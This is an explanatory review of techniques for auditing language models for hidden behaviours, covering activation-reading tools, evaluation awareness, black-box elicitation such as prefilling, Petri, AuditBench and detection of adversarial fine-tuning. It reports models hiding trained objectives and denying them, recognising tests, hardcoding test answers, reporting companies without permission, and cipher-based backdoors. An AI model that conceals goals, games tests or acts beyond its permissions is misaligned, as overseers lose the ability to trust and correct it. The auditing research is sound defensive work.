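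Methods that translate activations into single words avoid the naming step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced one that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point, including some that never appear in its answer. The J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues applied to weight differences, refines this method. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), it does so mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. The auditor still has to work out how the words relate, because "reward", "even" and "test" could describe several quite different situations.

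### Asking a second model about the activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The auditor gives it an activation and a question, such as what language the text is in, and it replies in a sentence. To train one, researchers need activations paired with questions they already know the answers to. They can get these by putting an instruction into a conversation. For example, if a user asks for a paradox involving quantum mechanics, the researchers know roughly what the model is about to discuss and can write a question about it.

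Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several such oracles and found that simple changes to a question's wording shifted their scores by up to 10% in either direction. The oracles also made things up with confidence. When asked about an activation from a request to bypass an electronic lock, one invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

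A question also gives the oracle a hint. If the auditor asks whether the model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer while barely using the activation. The oracle also may not work on the unfamiliar cases an auditor cares about, because its training examples have to come from cases where researchers know the answer. Goel and colleagues had the same problem with their adapters, which could describe hidden topics or news stories but not both.

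### Translating activations into text and back

The natural language autoencoder is Anthropic's attempt to get readable text without asking a question or knowing the right answer. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and has to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the two activations match:

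loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is the description of h and R(z) is the reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. They first train both models on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

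This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score went up. The researchers checked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

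False statements are a bigger problem. One description for a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned, and one for a couplet about a carrot included a line about wearing a white jacket. Statements were right more often when they covered the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training. An auditor can check a statement about the text by rereading it, but has no similar way to check a statement about what the model was planning.

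The method also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The method generates hundreds of tokens of description for each activation, so reading a whole transcript this way becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

Anthropic has released training code and trained autoencoders for several open models, which saves an outside auditor most of the training cost. It has also put a demonstration online with Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model internals. An autoencoder trained for one model also seemed to work on fine-tuned versions of it, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. Most of their published evidence concerns Claude models, whose weights are not public.

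### Signs that a model recognises a test

Any audit that involves running the model can fail if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Researchers usually detect this recognition, called evaluation awareness, by looking for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model chose not to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test in its reasoning. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

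To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model read the description for each token. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the rate as 16% for a test of destructive behaviour in coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

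A transcript counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so false alarms add up. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware. Comparing the percentages for tests and real use is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. Even that comparison could mislead if the verbaliser is merely responding to the style of test questions.

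To check the measure, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also steered the model with a vector for being tested, and the measure rose and fell with it. This is weaker evidence, because it mainly shows that the autoencoder can detect a direction the researchers added themselves.

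The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it suspected a test. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark didn't always mention the suspicion. The rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model recognised the test 20% of the time.

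### Finding a planted motive

Planted behaviour allows a stricter test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. This version put chocolate in recipes and had dozens of other odd habits. It had read about all of them in documents on an invented Oxford study. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the reason for these habits.

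Without access to the training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents with other tools, including a sparse autoencoder, succeeded less than 3% of the time. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Both autoencoders were trained on general text that did not include the invented study, but the natural language autoencoder had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model, whose weights already contained some information about the study.

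The choice of layer mattered a great deal. The output of autoencoders for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model flaws, while the output for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual habits. An auditor who had tried only the later layer could easily have concluded that the habits had no common cause. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of habits agents found.

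### Whether the model uses what the description mentions

The main objection to all these methods is that they can produce a readable description of an activation that has little to do with how the model reached its answer. Models represent plenty of information that they don't use for the task at hand. A verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred. Auditors can test for this by changing the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the description.

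Minder and colleagues did this by removing their trace. At every token, they replaced the fine-tuned model's component along δ with the base model's. For example, if an activation had only two numbers and δ pointed along the first, a base activation of (1, 2) and a fine-tuned activation of (4, 3) would give (1, 3). All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, by much more than when the researchers used randomly chosen activation differences in place of δ. Two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text. The models had therefore been using the trace to predict the fine-tuning data, and in those two it had worsened predictions of other text, as overfitting would.

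A natural language autoencoder allows a more specific test because the auditor can edit its description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made similar changes to related words. The reconstructor turned both descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activation at that point. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the altered lines were odd.

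The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the push might have made that word more likely everywhere. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt gave a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token in the system prompt and added the resulting difference at that token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. The edit changed the description of the incentive rather than the answer, so this is better evidence that the model was using what the description mentioned. But small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

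Each of these tests checks one statement, but a description contains many. A failed test is also ambiguous. When the researchers replaced the activation in the couplet instead of adding a difference to it, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The plan may have been spread over several tokens, or had its main effect at another layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports early work on sparse autoencoders in which a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. This could help auditors choose what to test.

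Some of the best corroboration for the descriptions came from the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Long before the model wrote any of the other language, the descriptions referred to it, as if the user's English were a translation. The researchers suspected that some training examples were faulty because the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they found such examples. Someone auditing a downloaded model can form the same suspicion but usually has no training data to search.

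A description that reveals nothing suspicious is even harder to confirm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some of its internal information, such as a backdoor's trigger, into words. Goel and colleagues' adapters never reported a three-digit trigger code, which suggests that this problem occurs in practice.

### Monitoring with imperfect tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, but found this difficult. By December 2026, the team was concentrating instead on safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. The team has had more success translating activations into text, and tools that do this form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in production. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough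 to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from complete explanations a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Demand for these tools is growing because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood".

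For an auditor with a downloaded model, the most defensible use of these tools is to decide which prompt changes to test next.

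## What can be found from outputs alone?

The simplest way to find a hidden behaviour is to ask the model about it, but that fails if the model has learned to deny it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models often revealed their behaviours when asked, so the researchers collected the prompts that had worked and trained the models to resist them.

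### Getting past a denial

A model that denies a behaviour may still show it. After this training the models rarely confessed, but flattery and self-promotion still appeared in their ordinary answers. Other behaviours appear only in certain circumstances. One group of models becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, so a single question won't reveal it. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Auditors therefore vary the subject, the length of the conversation, who the user claims to be, and the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model.

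They can also change the raw prompt format, because the model continues the text whoever is supposed to be speaking at that point. Imagine a travel assistant that somebody has trained to steer customers towards an invented airline, Kestrel Air, and to deny doing so. If a user asks which airline it favours, it answers that it has no favourite. An auditor can put the same question in three other formats:

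| Format | What the auditor writes | What the model has to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | The user's question, the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and "The airline I favour is" | Its own half-finished answer |
| User's turn | The question, the assistant's denial, the marker that opens the user's turn, and "Come on, we both know it's" | The user's half-finished message |
| Plain text | No markers, just "Which airline does the travel assistant favour? Testers found that it recommends" | A half-finished article |

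Prefilling prevents the model from opening with a denial. After "The airline I favour is", the most probable continuation is a name. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* on models with three kinds of secret. When they prefilled either the assistant's answer or the user's message, an auditing model identified two of the secrets (the user's gender and an encoded instruction in the prompt) more than 90% of the time. These methods did much worse on the third secret, a word that the model would only hint at, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed it in English. Results improved notably when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

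Having the model write the user's turn may work because training usually teaches the assistant to keep the secret, and the model may not do so when it writes as somebody else. The invented users can also resemble the ones in the training data. When Sheshadri and colleagues had the models that favoured Anthropic researchers write user messages, the users claimed to work at Anthropic. An auditing agent then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies, and it identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely did so with ordinary chat alone. It is a little surprising that the second model's invented users revealed anything, because that model had learned its behaviour from example conversations in which training scored only the assistant's replies.

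Given plain text as a prompt, a model continues the document instead of answering as an assistant. This is most useful when the model learned its behaviour from documents. Half of the *AuditBench* models were trained on 40,000 invented reports about their own behaviour, and text completion was particularly effective on them when a second model supplied varied prompts.

All three formats can suggest a bias that doesn't exist, because a model that favours no airline will still name one when it completes the sentence. An auditor can check for this by giving the base model the same unfinished text. Suppose the fine-tuned model names Kestrel Air in 45 of 50 continuations, while the base model names a dozen different airlines. This difference suggests that the fine-tuned model favours Kestrel Air, and the auditor can then ask it for ordinary travel advice to see whether its recommendations are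 skewed too.

It helps to try many unfinished sentences, because any one of them may fail. In what Sheshadri and colleagues call scaffolded prompting, an auxiliary model writes varied prompts for one technique, a program runs them all, and the auditor gets every prompt with its output. The auditor can add a hint about what to look for. Auditing agents that had to write their own prompts used the same techniques poorly. They never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When they prefilled an answer, they often chose words that the audited model would probably have written anyway.

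### Control of the prompt format

These methods don't examine weights or activations, but most of them need control over the raw prompt. Anyone who downloads a model has that control permanently, while a hosted service can withdraw it.

Anthropic's older interface for its Claude models, for example, accepted a whole conversation as one string, whereas the newer one takes a list of labelled messages. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to developers as a powerful technique. Claude 4.6 and later models don't support it, according to a changelog from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* announced a version of its Python library without the old text-completion interface or the settings that control how randomly the model picks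 its tokens.

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes two further limits. Users can't switch off the model's reasoning, and if they edit an earlier message, the service may reject the request or discard the reasoning that came after it. A company may have good reasons for such changes, since prefilling can also be used to attack a model. But outside auditors lose a method with each change, and a test that worked on an older model may be impossible on a newer one.

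### Auditing agents and Petri

An auditing agent is a language model that chooses a prompt, reads the answer and decides what to try next. The agent in *AuditBench*, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model checks whether any guess is right. Researchers can run such an agent 16 times on the same model, while a human team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. But the scoring is generous, because an auditor who reports ten suspicions about a real model leaves someone else to find out which, if any, are true.

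Anthropic released Petri, a widely used auditing agent, as open-source software in October 2025. In May 2026, it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI, so that people would see the results as independent of any AI company.

A Petri audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. One built-in seed tests for sycophancy towards a user having a manic episode. From the seed, an auditor model invents the user, writes a system prompt and holds a conversation with the target model. It can simulate tools and, when the target resists, go back to an earlier point in the conversation. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy and awareness of being tested, and cites the messages that justify each score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 seeds,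 38 scoring dimensions and conversations of up to 30 turns.

Petri can also help an auditor find out what a behaviour depends on. In some simulated companies, models that discovered wrongdoing tried to report it to outsiders without permission. Anthropic changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that these attempts depended heavily on how much freedom to act the system prompt gave the model and whether the company's leaders were involved. Some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy. The researchers inferred from outputs alone that the models may have been following the pattern of a whistleblower story more than trying to prevent harm.

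Petri's scores are harder to interpret than its transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the absolute values depend on how many seeds give a model a chance to show the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. The audits in that release used 181 seeds and a scale from 0 to 1. If only ten seeds gave a model a chance to deceive its user, and it scored 1 on each of them, its average deception score would be about 0.06. The scores are therefore mainly useful for comparing models on the same seeds.

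The seeds also leave some behaviours untested. Anthropic acknowledged that the 111 scenarios in its first tests were too few to explore many unusual cases, and has since added more. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent the results of Petri audits run with 106 default seeds, which mostly gave the model opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. The results made the agent better at recognising some behaviours and worse at recognising others. It recognised models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without Petri, but models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. Many agents used their own questions to follow up Petri's themes, such as self-preservation, and explored less on their own. Users can write new seeds, but they must first think of the behaviour to test.

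Models may also detect that a Petri conversation is artificial. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor model. These changes roughly halved how often Claude models mentioned being tested. They also led several models to take fewer unrequested actions, apparently because some of them missed the temptations, which now appeared later and among more routine material. A lower score after such a change therefore doesn't show that a model has become safer.

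Later work by Anthropic tested how realistic the audits were by asking a model to distinguish them from transcripts of real use. The model mistook the audit for the real transcript only 4.6% of the time, while 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised this to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the target cheated on its task.

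### An agent that can read the training data

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) examines how a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could catch malicious jobs before anyone uses the result. The paper's auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the customer's training data and prompt both the original and the fine-tuned model. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

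The researchers tested it on eight adversarial fine-tunes and five benign ones, all made from hosted GPT models, and audited each 20 times. They chose attacks that would be hard to detect. In one, all the harmful training examples were written in a cipher, and the fine-tuned model answered harmful questions only when they were in that cipher. The agent worked out the cipher after reading three training examples and used it to ask both models a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one answered the question.

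With all its tools, the agent flagged 56.2% of the audits of adversarial models, at a threshold that also flagged 1% of the audits of benign ones. The results with fewer tools show how much it relied on the training data:

| What the agent could do | Adversarial audits flagged at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Send prompts to both models | 1.4% |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
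| Read the training data | 23.1% |
| Read the data and send prompts | 20.3% |
| The same, and adapt the harmful requests to a suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, with summaries of the whole dataset and Python | 56.2% |

The exact percentages are sensitive to one or two benign audits with very high scores, which can make a set of tools look useless. There were only 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false positive rate means one audit, and the researchers set the threshold on the same audits that they report. At this threshold, the agent flagged just 4.2% when it had every tool except Python. At a 5% false positive rate, it flagged almost the same share with Python (60.1%) as without it (59.5%).

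Some of those high scores were arguably correct. The researchers had classed a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text as benign, but it occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't particularly helpful or coherent. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough auditor can get a benign model to misbehave. A more thorough auditing agent will find more real attacks, but also more faults that nobody planted.

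Combining several audits helped a great deal. A second agent read the reports of ten audits, each with access to the data and both models, and could investigate further before giving its own score. With no false positives, this method flagged 49.4% of the adversarial cases, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same access.

The first row of the table is closest to the situation of someone who downloads a model and its base, because they usually lack the training data. The 1.4% probably understates what they could achieve, since Egler's agent could send only single questions and could not prefill answers. The researchers expect both prefilling and longer conversations to help.

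### What the auditor already suspects

The training data was useful because the agent could work out from it what to try. Nobody would send a model questions in an unknown cipher without a reason. Outputs are evidence of how a model behaves on the prompts it was given, and auditors choose those prompts according to what they suspect.

Published success rates often depend on the auditor having some of this knowledge. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditing model what kind of secret to look for. In the gender experiment, they told it that the target had information about the user's gender. It only had to choose between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know that gender was the subject.

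In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) varied how much the auditors knew. Their test models had a hidden loyalty to a particular person that showed only in narrow circumstances. The auditors tried direct questions, prefilled answers, plain text completion and having the model write the user's turns. They detected nothing until they knew whom the loyalty served, even if they knew that models can have secret loyalties. Even with the person's name, no technique revealed the loyalty in more than 17% of attempts on any model.

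Suspicion also affects how auditors interpret what they see. Petri's summaries of the *AuditBench* models that become more enthusiastic over time described this change, but the agents that read the summaries mistook it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

A trusted base model reduces this dependence, because the auditor can compare the two models' answers without first deciding what kind of difference to look for. Bulut's twelve-run comparison found most of the web-address backdoors this way. But if a hidden behaviour has no effect outside its trigger, the auditor still needs a reason to try the right input.

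### What a clean result supports

If an auditor examines only outputs and doesn't see a behaviour on the inputs tried, the model may still have it. A rare behaviour can easily escape thousands of random tests.

As in Kaur's example of a guided search, the strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the auditor finds the behaviour when it is present. The agent in *AuditBench*, using ordinary chat, identified the models that protect animals in 60 of 64 runs. A clean result from it would therefore be fairly strong evidence that an unknown model lacks a similar habit. The agent rarely identified the models that favour Anthropic researchers, so a clean result would be almost no evidence against favouritism. Both estimates assume the unknown model resembles the test models.

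In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. The researchers conclude only that Anthropic's audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company.

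When an audit finds no problems, a useful report lists the prompts, formats, system prompts, sampling settings and number of attempts, as well as the behaviours the auditor was looking for. Someone who later has a more specific suspicion can then check whether the audit covered it.

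## Do auditors with access to the internals find more?

In several tests, access to a model's internals has helped auditors less than a 2024 argument by Casper and colleagues would suggest. They argued from a survey of techniques that auditors need this access. The tests provide more direct evidence. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model, give the model to auditors with different kinds of access, and count how many find it.

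### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known trial. It used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that puts chocolate in recipes, on which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested their natural language autoencoder. The researchers taught this model that reward models have 52 flaws, all of them invented, and trained it to exploit 47. The model then also exploited flaws left out of this training. The behaviours that exploit the 52 flaws have nothing in common except that they supposedly earn high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing high scores. They also trained it never to admit this.

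Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. After the teams had explored it freely, the organisers gave each one an odd habit and asked what caused it and which other habits had the same cause. Three teams traced the habits to the reward-model flaws and identified all 52. The fourth team, which failed, had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals.

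We can't tell from the game which of the two the fourth team needed more, but the data seems more likely. Each successful team made its breakthrough by finding the small part of the training data that described the flaws. It could then read the list, or prompt the model for all its information about flaws in reward models. Anthropic calls access to the data crucial, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model. It also notes that one small part of the data may not explain a real model's problems.

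The fastest success came from a single researcher, who took 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the features that became active. One feature responded most strongly to the training documents about reward-model flaws. When Anthropic gave the same sentence to an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, it found the documents just as well, so the result was not a clear win for interpretability.

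The sparse autoencoder did better than a search of the data for similar text when the starting point was an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. The search brings up other recipes. With the autoencoder, the researchers found that some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model flaws, and they established that these features were responsible for the chocolate by switching them on and off. Even so, Anthropic concluded that its work did not yet show whether interpretability adds value to an audit in practice.

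Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has the internals but not the training data. None of the four teams was in that position, but the agents in the later experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were closer to it because they had no training data. The natural language autoencoder helped these agents find the motive more often, but most of those audits still failed.

### Models that keep a secret

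Cywiński and colleagues also compared prompting with white-box tools on their models, which hid a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. The auditor was a small language model. It received one prompt and answer, plus either information from inside the audited model or a new answer obtained with a prompting technique.

On everyday prompts, which require the model to use its secret, the internal information made the auditor's guesses considerably better in most cases. To check where the improvement came from, the researchers extracted the same kind of information from the model as it was before fine-tuning. That information didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it. The encoded instruction was an exception, because the original model could already decode some of the text.

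The ranking changed on prompts that asked for the secret directly, where prefilling the answer or having the model write the user's turn worked best for the instruction and the gender. White-box tools also beat the plain transcript, but by less. The researchers' explanation is that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so its activations during a refusal often contain nothing about the secret.

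White-box tools did best on the secret word. In one example, the model refused to name its word while the logit lens listed "gold" and its Turkish and Spanish translations. The logit lens outputs single tokens, so a one-word secret suits it. Prefilling did better on this secret when the researchers asked for the word in another language, so even this result depends partly on how hard the black-box auditor tries.

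The white-box methods ranked higher in an earlier version of the paper. In the later version, prefilling-based techniques work best on two of the three secrets. The researchers say a person or a capable language model might uncover these secrets just by talking to the model for longer, in which case neither kind of technique would be necessary.

### AuditBench

Three secrets are a small sample, and each was trained into a model in only one way. Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench* to vary both the behaviour and the training. They implanted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, training one version of the model on invented reports about its behaviour and the other on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary.

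The researchers then trained each version not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method trains the model on its own confessions, rewritten so that they no longer reveal the behaviour. The stricter method, called KTO, also penalises the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training against confession gives the 56 models. Before the training against confession, the models that had learned from reports confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those that had learned from conversations on about 9%. After KTO, these rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

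In all 13 configurations, the auditing agent could chat with the model and write its system prompt. In 12 of them, it also had one extra tool. The agent ran 16 audits per model in each configuration, for a total of 896 audits per configuration. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
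| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with prompts written by a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts written by a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the five white-box tools came close to the top three. They were two kinds of steering vector, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. Their value depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model:

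| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of a white-box tool, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reports | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Milder | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Invented reports | KTO | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Example conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 percentage points |

The white-box tools helped on the easiest models, those in the first row, but scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the same models. The strongest of the five white-box tools were the activation oracle and a steering vector derived from prefilled confessions. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped little on any type of model.

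Plain chat succeeds in more than a third of audits even though the models were trained not to confess. When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark on the forum LessWrong, readers asked why, and one who had talked to the researchers gave several reasons. Allowing ten guesses makes an audit easy to pass, the training against confession worked on many behaviours but not at all on others, and it is hard to make a model hide a behaviour when the prompts are unlike those in training. The average therefore combines some behaviours that chat nearly always reveals with others that it hardly ever reveals.

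### Tools that agents fail to use

A tool can produce the right clue without the auditor finding the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure a tool's quality without involving an agent, they had a language model judge whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this measure did not help when an agent used them.

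For example, when these models get an impossible programming problem, they write code that just returns the answers the tests expect, and present it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder produced features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This clue gave the agents the right subject, but they could not guess what was wrong. They asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried a problem that would have exposed the behaviour.

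Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated. On the models that were otherwise easiest to audit, the agent did 11 percentage points worse with this tool than with chat alone. Adding access can make an audit worse because a noisy tool takes up time that the agent could have spent on its own questions.

The agents also made too little use of good tools. In most runs where text completion was available, they never tried it. When agents wrote their own prompts, they succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version, in which a second model writes the prompts, reliably revealed. Both versions have the same access to the model. Across the whole benchmark, having a second model write the prompts raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points, far more than any white-box tool added on average to any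 group of models.

When white-box tools helped, it was mostly by suggesting what to ask about. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only in discussions of specific laws. On one of the easier models, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and noticed that the model's objections were limited to AI. The activation oracle led to 14 successes and scaffolded prefilling to 15, so here internals and outputs were about equally good at suggesting the topic.

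### How the behaviour got there

The hardest models in *AuditBench* had learned their behaviour from conversations and been trained with KTO. On these, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion succeeded mostly on models that had learned from reports, where completing a document resembles the original training. A ranking of tools on one type of model is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

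In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for white-box tools. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk, and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often when the subject came up and hardly ever otherwise. If a tool then worked on one model and failed on another with the same quirk, the strength of the quirk could not easily explain the difference.

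Six of the methods added the quirk by fine-tuning a finished model, as most research on auditing does. The seventh added it at an earlier stage of training. OLMo, one of the models, has public training data, so the researchers could change a small part of the data to fit the quirk and then repeat the stage in which the model learned to prefer some answers over others. The model learned the quirk along with everything else taught at that stage, which is closer to how an unplanned behaviour might arise.

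The activation oracle, steering, the logit lens and a related lens gave very different results depending on how the quirk was trained into the model. No training method consistently made quirks the easiest to detect across quirks, tools and models, but quirks trained in the more realistic way were often among the hardest. Quirks were even harder to detect in models that had learned them by training on the answers of another model that had the quirk. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

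In the study, white-box tools did reveal some of the quirks on prompts unrelated to them, while a language model that read only the answers found almost nothing about most of them. On those prompts, the internals contained information that the outputs lacked. However, an auditor who happened to ask about food would presumably have noticed the Italian dishes, and white-box tools may be less useful on real models than on models with narrow fine-tuning.

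### Clinical networks with and without their weights

The clearest evidence that weights can be unnecessary comes from much smaller networks. In *Computation, not weight access*, Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang trained networks on simulated patients to predict death within a month of a type of brain haemorrhage. Most of the networks had a planted relationship involving invented laboratory values. For example, the risk might start to rise once value 3 exceeded 6, or rise only if values 5 and 8 were both high. The values had neutral names, so medical knowledge didn't help in finding the relationship.

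GPT-6 Astra had to explain each network and write a simpler formula that reproduced its predictions. Astra passed if the formula contained the planted relationship, in the right direction and with at least half its real strength. In one condition, Astra had the weights in its prompt and no tools. In the others, it could run code with access to either the weights and a prediction function or only the prediction function.

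| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator with weights and predictions | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 2,817 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

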